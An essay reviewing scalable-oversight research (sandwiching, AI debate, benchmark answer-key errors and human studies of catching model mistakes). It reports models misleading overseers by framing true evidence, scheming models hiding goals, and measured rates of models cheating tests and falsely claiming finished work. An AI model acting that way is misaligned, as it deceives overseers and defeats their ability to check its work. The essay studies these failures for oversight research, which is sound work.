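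A score on a checkable task might not reveal that the model has misled the overseer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers an overseer who verifies the right claim but comes away with an interpretation of the evidence that the model chose strategically. The model can do this without saying anything false, through the way it frames true evidence. On a multiple-choice question, this overseer gets full marks for picking the correct option, whatever else the model has led them to believe.

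Bowman and colleagues conceded that unambiguous multiple-choice questions are unrealistic and common on the web. They also expected oversight to matter most when a model helps with something quite different from what it was trained to do.

### Research that people judge badly

A recent version of the worry concerns AI safety research itself, much of which some researchers hope to hand to AI agents. Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that the idea is attractive because making superintelligent AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Bowkis, Buhl and their two colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey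 Irving, was among the three people who proposed AI debate in 2018.

They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts reliably agree on whether the proof works. Deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy, because reasonable experts may disagree. Their definition differs slightly from Cotra's, which depends on whether an adequate automatic training signal exists. They also point out that a fuzzy task can be easy to supervise. Most people would struggle to define what makes an image show a bus, but they can easily tell whether one does. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

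In one plan, each generation of agents helps researchers assess whether the next one is safe by estimating the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goal. Researchers can't measure this directly by putting a powerful model where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much those tests reveal about whether the model is scheming. If developers train the agents on human ratings of these assessments, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that people miss.

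Nineteenth-century physicists made this kind of mistake when they widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on later work to correct its errors, as physics did, because developers who trust an overly optimistic assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

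Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would tip off the model taking the test. The mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer used to human errors might not check the file names.

In another of their examples, an agent writes ten papers, none of which contains a mistake of its own. Each provides some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI assistants behave. To take invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper would double those odds. If the papers were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024 and leave about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared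 theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight proposals can handle tasks that require judgment. They consider debate, amplification (in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that work on parts of it) and recursive reward modeling (in which people use AI assistants to judge the output of a more capable AI). All three are meant to break a hard task into easier pieces, but some of the pieces will still need judgment. For example, someone may have to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is scheming. The proposals rely on one person being able to answer each such question clearly and correctly. Breaking up the task still helps if the pieces are easier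 to judge than the whole, but the researchers consider it an open question how often they are in safety research.

The other difficulty is combining judgments about the parts into a judgment about the whole. In debate, a claim breaks down into a deductive argument, so a judge can settle the claim by checking the disputed step. But a safety assessment consists of probabilities that depend on one another, as in the ten papers, and existing proposals have no satisfactory way to combine them.

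Benchmarks can fail to reveal this second difficulty. A person who answers 100 MMLU questions gets 100 separate marks and never has to combine the answers into one conclusion, so a method that leads people to count the same evidence ten times could still do well. The overconfident pooled vote in the 2022 experiment was a small example of the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and examples, but they didn't compare methods. They say it is unclear whether the existing proposals will work, so all of them might fail on hard-to-verify tasks, with none overtaking another. Their evidence about current models also supports only part of the case. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. This shows that models produce false successes, but people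 caught them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, and expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

They still want to use tasks with known answers. One of their proposals is to test oversight on tasks that only experts can judge, which is very close to what Cotra proposed in 2021.

### Getting what one can measure

When Cotra published her proposal, the reader who predicted systems that look good without being good raised a related objection, summed up as "you get what you can measure." The reader argued that a project that judges its success entirely by human feedback will be useless at best and may do harm, because its outputs will impress people whether or not they are good.

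The reader illustrated this with *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a thought experiment by johnswentworth. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works, and its owner shares the plans online. But the owner never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and the model would have answered yes. A benchmark can't easily test for this failure because it supplies the questions, so an overseer might answer them all correctly and still not think to ask an important one.

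The reader thought sandwiching was the most promising part of Cotra's post because it tackled the problem directly. But they gave an 80% chance that, without a major conceptual advance, nobody would solve it in a way that carries over between domains.

Cotra shared the worry but disagreed that projects relying on human feedback alone would produce the most impressive results, because a real success at sandwiching would impress machine-learning researchers much more. The reader replied that making something impressive is far easier than solving a hard problem, so most impressive "solutions" would probably avoid the hard part. Cotra answered that this assumed the problem was too hard for anyone to solve, when few people had tried and nobody knew whether it was pretty easy or very hard. The reader pointed out that business owners have hired lawyers for centuries without finding a good way to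 supervise them. In a later discussion, Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

Cotra's answer gives researchers a reason to attempt the hard version of the problem, but it doesn't explain how they would know they had solved it. An answer key partly solves this, but if researchers use one to select the highest-scoring methods, they will get methods that are good at questions with known answers. Whether those methods are also good at other questions depends on whether the ranking of methods stays the same, which neither Cotra nor the reader had the data to determine in 2021.

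### What a failed test can rule out

Defenders of answer keys can still argue that a benchmark can eliminate bad methods even if it can't identify the best one, because a method that fails on easy, checkable tasks is unlikely to succeed on hard ones.

This is reasonable for some failures. If a method leads overseers to accept false quotations they could have checked in seconds, there is little reason to expect them to do better when there is nothing to check. But a method that only finishes second hasn't failed in this sense. In the hypothetical example, a researcher who discarded Y because it trails by 12 points on the benchmark would lose the better method for the real work.

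The two studies in *Confirmation bias* tested simple ways of helping human judges answer questions from several fields. One presented opposing arguments, and the other had the model guide the judge's own research. Overall, judges did no better with either than with open consultancy.

Discarding both methods on this evidence would be premature. The researchers conclude that helping people is not trivial, at least when the aim is to outperform a model that is already highly accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, even a perfect method can add only ten percentage points. The same method might help much more where the model is often wrong.

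Bowman and colleagues made a similar point about the whole field in 2022. Current systems differ in many ways from the future systems that worry researchers, so oversight techniques are often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" when people try them today. A method can therefore show no benefit on a benchmark because the task didn't require it.

The case for discarding a method is strongest when the model made enough mistakes for good oversight to show a benefit, and when researchers know why the method failed and expect the same problem on harder tasks. But discarding failed methods, however carefully, does not help researchers choose among the rest.

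## The case against taking expert answers as the standard

In the hypothetical comparison of X and Y, the researcher picked the worse oversight method even though every answer in the key was correct. Real keys also contain mistakes. Experts write many of these keys, and they can be wrong, disagree with one another, or give an opinion on something that only the person asking can decide. Matching an expert key shows that an overseer can agree with specialists, which is usually a good sign but doesn't guarantee that the overseer is right.

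### What a key can stand for

An answer key can represent the truth, current expert opinion, or the overseer's idealized judgment, which is what the overseer would conclude with full information, enough time and no reasoning errors. These are often the same. For example, 391 is not prime, mathematicians agree that it isn't, and anyone who keeps trying divisors will find that it equals 17 × 23.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors were wrong about what causes stomach ulcers. They blamed stress and excess acid, but in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. A grader using a medical answer key from 1975 would have marked "bacteria" wrong, although an overseer with full information would have chosen it.

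Idealized judgment can also differ from expert opinion when the answer depends on what someone wants. Suppose oncologists agree that more chemotherapy would give a patient about three extra months, mostly in the hospital. One patient who understood this perfectly might accept and another might refuse, without either making a mistake. If the answer key is "accept" because most oncologists recommend the treatment, the second patient's choice counts as an error.

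Idealized judgment is hard to observe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano once described a person's considered judgment as what they would answer after a few days with all their normal tools and an oracle that could tell them their own considered judgment on any other question. Nobody can run this procedure, but researchers can sometimes get close by removing a constraint. QuALITY's key, which people settled without a time limit, records roughly what the hurried participants in the 2022 chat experiment would have decided if they had read the whole story. The key to GPQA, the benchmark of graduate-level science questions, instead records the opinions of specialists, and most non-experts could not have become specialists in a few extra hours.

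### How GPQA got its key

David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA in 2023, partly to test oversight. Bowman explained in slides from that year, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that they wanted questions that would require even smart, careful people with good resources to rely on the AI debaters. The long-term goal was to use language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer.

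People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options. Another expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it. The writer could then revise it once before a second expert tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question. They could use the web without restriction and were offered large bonuses for correct answers. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the dataset cost about $120,000.

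*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that the non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average but got only 34% right, compared with 25% from guessing. Such questions suit a sandwiching experiment because web searches are not enough to answer them.

The experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, they acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%. The other 26% are an unknown mix of flawed questions and good questions on which the expert lacked some knowledge or made an unacknowledged mistake.

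Most researchers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both checking experts chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. This removes many bad questions, but two experts can agree for different reasons, or for a wrong one. One physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. The first expert admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that the wording was wrong because Kraus operators describe a process that changes a state, not the state itself. The writer had already used the one revision allowed, so the wording stayed. After the dataset's release, a physicist noted that readers could still identify the intended option as correct.

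Later checks suggest that Diamond's answer key is good but imperfect. New experts reviewed its 198 questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with marked errors, and disagreed with the question writers on seven (3.5%). In several of these cases, one of the original checkers had already expressed doubt.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for wrong answer keys by comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models. On six of 165 Diamond questions, the weaker models answered almost at random while the stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks wrong. The paper still treats the key as correct, because non-experts can't reliably settle questions in these subjects. It suggests that the stronger models chose wrong options designed to tempt non-experts. But the same pattern would appear if the stronger models were right and the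 key was wrong. Only a specialist, who might also be wrong, could tell which explanation is correct.

### Errors in other keys

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI, consists of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A computer can check each final answer, so grading requires no subjective judgment. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid and began a human review.

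Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released on June 12, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. An error in a problem doesn't always make the stored answer wrong, but expert vetting had missed many errors, and AI helped find them.

Other subjects have similar problems. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score solutions to real software problems, found tests that reject correct solutions. Reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analyzed from MMLU, the benchmark used in the 2022 chat experiment. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* claims that roughly that share of the expert-written test's answers in those subjects are likely wrong.

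### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose an overseer answers questions with two options. Let a be the share of questions the overseer truly gets right and e the share on which the key is wrong, and assume that the overseer's errors are independent of the key's. The overseer's answer matches the key when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also matches when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e, because there is only one wrong option. Therefore:

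measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, slightly more than the share *FindTheFlaws* marked unreliable in Diamond. An overseer who is truly right 98% of the time would score 93.2% (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05), and one who is right 90% of the time would score 86%.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Disagreements with the key in which the overseer is right |
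|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

An overseer who correctly disagrees with the answer key is marked wrong, because the researcher checks the answer only against the key. When the overseer is 75% accurate, most of the apparent errors are real, but at 98% accuracy almost three-quarters of them are errors in the key. A researcher who studied these "failures" to improve the method would then mostly be studying correct judgments.

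In debate experiments, experimenters use the answer key to decide which debater is honest. If the key is wrong, the debater labeled "honest" is defending a false answer and the one labeled "dishonest" is defending the true one. Experimenters then count a judge who correctly rejects the false answer as having been fooled by a dishonest model.

More accurate overseers still score higher on average as long as the key is right more than half the time, because the formula can be rewritten as e + (1 − 2e)a, which then rises with a. But the gap between the first two overseers shrinks from 8 points to 7.2.

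This depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be when a model has learned from the same textbooks as the question writers. Suppose the answer key is wrong on five of 100 questions. Overseer A judges every question correctly and scores 95. Overseer B accepts every answer from a model that makes the same five mistakes as the experts and no others. B is right on only 95 questions but scores 100. The researcher would conclude that deferring to the model works better than A's checking.

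Feedback can make this worse. In the 2022 experiment, participants saw the stored answer after each question, and Bowman planned to train debate judges with feedback on whether their answers were correct. When the answer key is wrong, such feedback would teach a judge to distrust a correct judgment.

### When the model passes the experts

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 with web search got 39% of the questions right, not much better than the non-experts. Bowman noted in his slides that full demonstrations with AI debaters would need better models.

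Models have since improved so much that the benchmark is now too easy for them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independently measured scores, lists GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows a top score of 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have reached their ceiling. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated."

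Artificial Analysis compares these scores with an expert accuracy of 65%, but that figure is probably too low, because it covers all the questions the team collected, before it removed the doubtful ones. The checking experts' accuracy on Diamond would be too high, because questions were selected for the set based on those experts' correct answers. The size of the models' lead over experts is therefore uncertain, but experts could do at most slightly better than a model that scores 96.3%.

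Sandwiching requires a model that is less reliable than the experts. Otherwise, the share of the gap closed, (assisted − baseline) / (expert − baseline), is not meaningful. Suppose unaided people score 34% and experts 74%. A person who accepted all of Astra's answers without judging them would score 96.3% and close (96.3 − 34) / (74 − 34), or about 156%, of the gap.

If the baseline is the model alone, the denominator is negative, so a person who makes the result worse gets a positive score. For example, someone who overruled some of Astra's correct answers and finished at 90% would score (90 − 96.3) / (74 − 96.3), or about 28%. These calculations mix figures from Diamond and the full set, so the exact percentages mean little, but the formula has the same problem whenever a model beats the experts.

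The few remaining errors are also hard to interpret. Astra's answers differ from the key on about seven of the 198 questions, and *FindTheFlaws* marked seven as unreliable. These may not be the same questions, but if the key were wrong on all seven unreliable ones, a model that answered everything correctly would score only 96.5%. A higher score could mean that the model had become better at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

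Researchers can still use GPQA with an older model, but this tests oversight of a model that developers have already surpassed. They can also instruct a strong model to defend wrong answers. This tests whether people can avoid being misled, which is useful but different from supervising a model that is meant to answer well and sometimes fails.

Epoch AI suggests that new reasoning benchmarks give up at least one familiar feature: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading or the superiority of human experts. It has itself given up expert superiority by collecting unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check for correctness, without relying on expert opinion. But such problems hardly need a human overseer, for the same reason that Cotra set aside Go. A sandwiching experiment needs experts to stay ahead of the model, so it would have to use images, longer projects or work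 that is hard to grade, and the last of these brings back the difficulty that answer keys were supposed to avoid.

### A lawyer's skill and a client's wishes

Health advice was a convenient first example for sandwiching because people largely agree on what makes medical advice good. In the discussion of Cotra's proposal, one reader argued that there is no such agreement on many questions about values. Suppose the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support abortion rights. If a method led the non-experts to train a model to give the experts' answers, it would count as a success, even though the non-experts might reject everything the model said.

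The reader then imagined applying the same method to the experts and reaching conclusions the experts found abhorrent. If the experts may refuse those conclusions, it is hard to see why the non-experts had to accept the first ones. People can disagree about values without anyone being mistaken, so the experts' answers can't serve as a neutral standard.

The reader who had warned about systems that only look good did not think this mattered much for AI safety. They thought the values that decide whether advanced AI is a disaster are mostly too obvious for anyone to mention, such as not wanting a garage generator that easily becomes a bomb. On this view, an AI that struggled only with contested moral questions would already have learned nearly everything important. This may be right about catastrophes, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure how well oversight works on contested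 questions.

The same reader's comparison with contracts shows what an expert's answer key can leave out. The lawyer, who stands in for the model, has the legal skill but doesn't know what the business owner wants. The expert is a business owner who also knows contract law. The test is whether the ordinary owner and the lawyer can together write a contract as good as the expert's.

The reader doubted that they usually could, and had seen similar problems at work. Product designers who could also code did far better than designers who had to explain to an engineer what they wanted. Even a well-meaning mortgage salesman may not find customers the loan they would choose if they understood mortgages.

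A second lawyer could not mark this test alone. They could say whether a clause is enforceable, but not whether this owner would give up some control of the company for a higher price. Most expert keys resemble the second lawyer's opinion. That is enough for a chemistry question, where the person asking just wants the right answer. For the contract, the standard should be the owner's idealized judgment, and another owner's would not do. A year of legal study might bring the owner close to it, but few researchers could pay for that. (Some experiments instead score the result against the user's own stated or hidden intent.)

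### How good a key has to be

Defenders of answer keys can reply that a key only has to be more accurate than the overseer. The table supports this reply for much of the existing research. People using the model in the 2022 chat experiment scored about 75%, and for an overseer at that level, a key with 5% errors would cause only about one in seven disagreements. Errors in the key also do little harm if researchers estimate how common they are and stop comparing methods above the resulting ceiling. The reply gets weaker as overseers improve, and it doesn't answer the objection about values, because a key that records what somebody else wants cannot be a better guide to what a person wants than that person's own judgment.

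Researchers can also find and correct errors. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses statistical patterns in models' answers to choose which questions experts should recheck. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it flagged had problems. Rechecking only the flagged questions saves experts a lot of time, though the 84% figure doesn't measure how many bad questions the method missed.

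*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited the answers in a test of medical calculations. AI reviewers checked each answer five times and flagged those they found suspicious at least four times. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin when helping to create the answer key, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Physicians agreed with the AI reviewers in all seven of their own reviews. The auditors suggested keeping unanswerable questions and changing the stored answer to "not available," so that a model would get credit for declining to answer.

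The evidence on whether such errors change model rankings is mixed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing badly written questions changed the rankings more than chance would explain. It also found that repairs can introduce new errors. For example, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added wrong options written by a language model, which left some questions with more than one correct answer. Both sources compare models rather than oversight methods, so neither shows whether correcting an answer key would change which method performs best.

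If researchers use AI to audit an answer key and change the key wherever strong models disagree with it, the key will gradually come to match the models' answers, and researchers will no longer be able to use it to find mistakes that the models share. They can reduce this risk by using models only to select questions for rechecking and having specialists answer those questions without seeing the models' answers. The specialists should also recheck a random sample of the other questions, because a model that makes the same mistake as the key won't flag it.

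## Do assisted non-experts catch the model's errors or only fill gaps in its knowledge?

Even a flawless answer key shows only whether a person's final answer was right, not how the person reached it. In the 2022 chat experiment, people using the assistant beat the assistant's own best score, and Bowman and colleagues thought the participants' questioning of it had helped. If so, people can find a model's errors in subjects they don't know, which oversight depends on.

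A team can also outscore both of its members because they know different things, even if neither notices the other's mistakes. At a pub quiz, someone who follows sports and someone who reads history will do better together than either would alone. Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* that something similar explains part of the gain on MMLU. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't.

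### Know or defer

The published scores are enough for a rough estimate of how well this strategy would do. Neither team published the following calculation.

Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4. People alone scored 57.2% on MMLU, so k is (0.572 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.43. Now suppose the same person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on a share m of those questions. Together they score:

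team accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

The assistant also scored 57.2% when asked each question directly. With m = 0.572, the formula predicts 0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572, or 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same steps give a k of about 0.31 and a prediction of 72.0%, almost five points below the actual score.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Share of answers people know (k) | 43% | 31% |
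| Prediction from the model's plain score | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Prediction from the model's best score | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The close match on MMLU doesn't prove that participants used this strategy. If m is the assistant's score in its best condition, the prediction fits the QuALITY result but misses the MMLU result by five points. Neither value of m is clearly right, because participants asked the assistant questions in their own ways. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer MMLU questions, and found that a model's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of people using it. Their dataset also records how people did without a model, so researchers could use it to test the know-or-defer account question by question.

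The match to within 0.2 points is also partly luck, because each human score comes from only 100 questions. If the unaided MMLU score had been four points higher or lower, the prediction would have moved by about 2.3 points.

The formula also assumes that people always know whether they know the answer, but someone who is sure of a wrong answer may overrule a model that was right. Another assumption is that the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the ones they don't, which is doubtful because famous facts are easier for both people and models. If the model got 70% of the questions that people knew, it would have gotten only about 48% of the others to average 57.2%, and the prediction would fall to 70.1%. Participants would then have gained about five points in some other way, perhaps by catching errors.

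People can also know part of an answer. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options, but can't choose between the other two, scores 50% unaided. Under the formula, this person counts as knowing a third of the answers, although they don't fully know any. They could catch the assistant's error whenever it picked an option they had ruled out, but this would still depend on knowledge that the assistant lacked.

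Total accuracy can't show which mixture of the two explanations is right, because several mixtures would produce the same score. For example, if people knew only 30% of the MMLU answers but corrected 18% of the assistant's errors on the remaining questions, the team would also score 75.4%.

### What happens when the model catches up

The two explanations have different implications for stronger models. Under know-or-defer, a person improves on the model only by knowing the answer to a question the model gets wrong. If the errors are independent, the gain over the model is k(1 − m). With k at 0.43, the gain is 18 points for the 2022 assistant, 11 points for a model that is right 75% of the time, and 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

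The gain can disappear even when the model makes many mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions. A model gets all of those right, along with 32 of the other 57, so it scores 75 and makes 25 errors. The person agrees with the model on the 43 questions and defers to it on the rest, so together they also score 75 and catch none of the model's 25 errors. *Confirmation bias* makes the general point that the strategy provides no meaningful oversight once the model's knowledge includes everything the person knows.

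Filling gaps is still useful to anyone who wants more correct answers from an imperfect model. Some gaps may never close, such as a lawyer's ignorance of what a client wants from a contract. But MMLU questions about chemistry or law don't depend on private information like this, and models have been steadily learning that material.

A person can catch errors by checking a model's reasoning without knowing the answer in advance. This skill might remain useful as models learn more, although it too could fail if the reasoning became too hard to follow or the mistakes too subtle to notice.

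### Longer conversations and wrong answers

*Confirmation bias* uses transcripts of the 2022 participants' conversations, along with data from an unpublished replication with a stronger model, to find out what the participants had done. If questioning the assistant was what helped, one might expect people who asked more questions to do better.

On MMLU, participants did worse. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger in the replication, at 3.6 and 5.8. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation at least once to cross-examine the assistant. Their accuracy was highest when they sent no messages, presumably because they already knew the answer.

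In the original data, each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. For someone with a 75% chance of being right, one more message would correspond to a chance of about 74%, and five more to about 68%.

This fits know-or-defer, but there is an obvious alternative: hard questions lead to longer conversations. Imagine that people get 95% of easy questions right after one message. On hard questions they would get 40% right after one message, but they keep going and reach 60% after six. Long conversations would then end in a wrong answer far more often than short ones, even though the extra messages had raised accuracy on hard questions by 20 points. (A doctor who orders more tests for sicker patients will similarly find that patients with more tests do worse.)

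The researchers' tests pool conversations about different questions, so they can't rule this out. A better test would compare long and short conversations about the same question, which might be possible with the existing data because all four participants answered the same set. Randomly limiting some people to one message would be better still. For now, the MMLU result is good evidence that people often answered easy questions from their own knowledge, but weak evidence that questioning the assistant didn't help on the other questions.

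On QuALITY, participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong, and the replication found no significant difference in conversation length either. The researchers think know-or-defer was of little use there, because participants hadn't had time to read the story and so couldn't know the answers. Participants may have contributed other skills, such as searching the text for the assistant's quotations. The estimate of k for QuALITY is therefore especially doubtful. It comes from people who spent all five minutes skimming the story, whereas people with the assistant spent part of that time typing questions.

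The QuALITY gain is thus the better evidence that people verified something. But they mostly checked whether a passage said what the assistant claimed, which any fluent reader can do. This doesn't show that the same readers could check a claim about contract law.

### Questions that people couldn't already answer

The same team then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would be little help. The 192 participants, recruited online through Prolific, each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people speak. When simply asked, the model answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. The model was a 2023 system from OpenAI, so the scores are now dated.

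Participants gave their own answer as a probability, then chatted with the model for as long as they liked, without access to the web, and gave a final probability. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right and passed on tips from the 2022 experiment, such as resetting the conversation to look for contradictions. Half the participants also saw a short argument by the model for each of the two answers. Some knew they could earn a £6 bonus if the model became much more accurate by imitating their questioning, but the bonus offer had no significant effect on accuracy.

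Without the model, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With it, they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

Under know-or-defer, they should have scored higher, at 77.5%. With two options, an unaided score of 55% implies a k of 0.10, and the formula gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75. Participants probably fell short because they were poor judges of what they knew. When they felt they were doing better than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time, so trusting those answers over a model that was right 75% of the time would usually have lowered their scores.

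The published figures also show roughly where participants did better and worse than the model. The model's original answer was right in 576 cases and wrong in 192. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases the model got wrong. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right in about 473 of the 576 it got right.

| | Model's original answer right | Model's original answer wrong |
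|---|---|---|
| Participant right | about 473 | 72 |
| Participant wrong | about 103 | 120 |
| Participant's accuracy | about 82% | 37.5% |

Participants overruled the model's original answer about 175 times, correcting 72 errors but turning about 103 right answers into wrong ones. They were right in 41% of those cases, and on a question with two options, overruling the model raises the score only if it is right more than half the time. Overruling at random would have been right only 25% of the time, so participants had some ability to tell which answers were wrong, but not enough to improve on the model's original score.

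The researchers read all 72 conversations in which participants corrected an error. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In 12 others, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, consulted an outside source against the rules, or apparently clicked the wrong option by mistake. In the other 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. By this count, participants exposed about one error in five through questioning.

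Those 40 cases show that people can sometimes catch errors in subjects they don't know. But the participants mainly looked for contradictions, and *Confirmation bias* warns that this would not work on a model that lies consistently or is consistently mistaken. The researchers got their best result by having the model imitate one participant who held unusually long conversations, which raised its accuracy on 72 similar questions from 75% to 84.9%. This may not have involved catching errors, since the researchers think the long exchanges mainly gave the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer. Today's reasoning models do much of this reconsidering by themselves.

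### Arguments for both answers

Showing participants an argument for each answer was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. Reading a case for the other answer should make that answer harder to ignore.

The arguments made participants more skeptical. Compared with other participants, those who saw the arguments shifted less toward the model's original answer during the chat and were significantly more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned statistical tests found no reliable benefit from the arguments.

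The better result on wrong answers came from an analysis the researchers had not committed to in advance, so it needs repeating. Still, Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with weak models as judges. Hearing both sides helped when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, but it did not help consistently overall.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study had little chance to check anything. They spent about seven minutes per question, had no outside sources and may not have cared much about the result. The second study in *Confirmation bias* removed most of these obstacles. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well enough on a small version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks.

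The questions had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Experts had written or adapted them so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer with a full explanation from an early version of GPT-4 and adjusted their estimate. The researchers said only that these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." Of the 48 answers, 36 were correct.

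Participants then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools and with their screens recorded, before giving a final estimate. A randomly chosen half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the verb in each option. The researchers hoped these questions would help participants find GPT-4's mistakes.

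The guidance didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone had scored 75%. Scores varied little enough within each group that a benefit of more than a point or two is unlikely. In the first wave of 67 participants, the guidance appeared to do slight harm, but this effect disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer.

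Weak guidance was part of the problem. A specialist reviewed the six suggestions for each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions overall were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had labeled high priority, the figure was 55%. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether better guidance would help.

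### Growing more confident in wrong answers

More worryingly, when participants did research to test GPT-4's answers, they became more confident even in the wrong ones. Their confidence had already risen when they first read the answers, and on average it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Their written explanations suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4 and treated finding nothing as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Others confirmed individual statements in GPT-4's explanation and concluded that the answer must be right, but an explanation can contain five true statements about a disease and still recommend the wrong operation.

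Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 40% of the wrong ones and never cast doubt on a right one. An answer that survives then has a 0.75/(0.75 + 0.15) chance of being right, or about 83%. But a careful researcher's confidence in the exposed answers should drop to about zero, so their average confidence in all the wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 50%. In the study, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, so participants either found very little that contradicted those answers or gave it too little weight.

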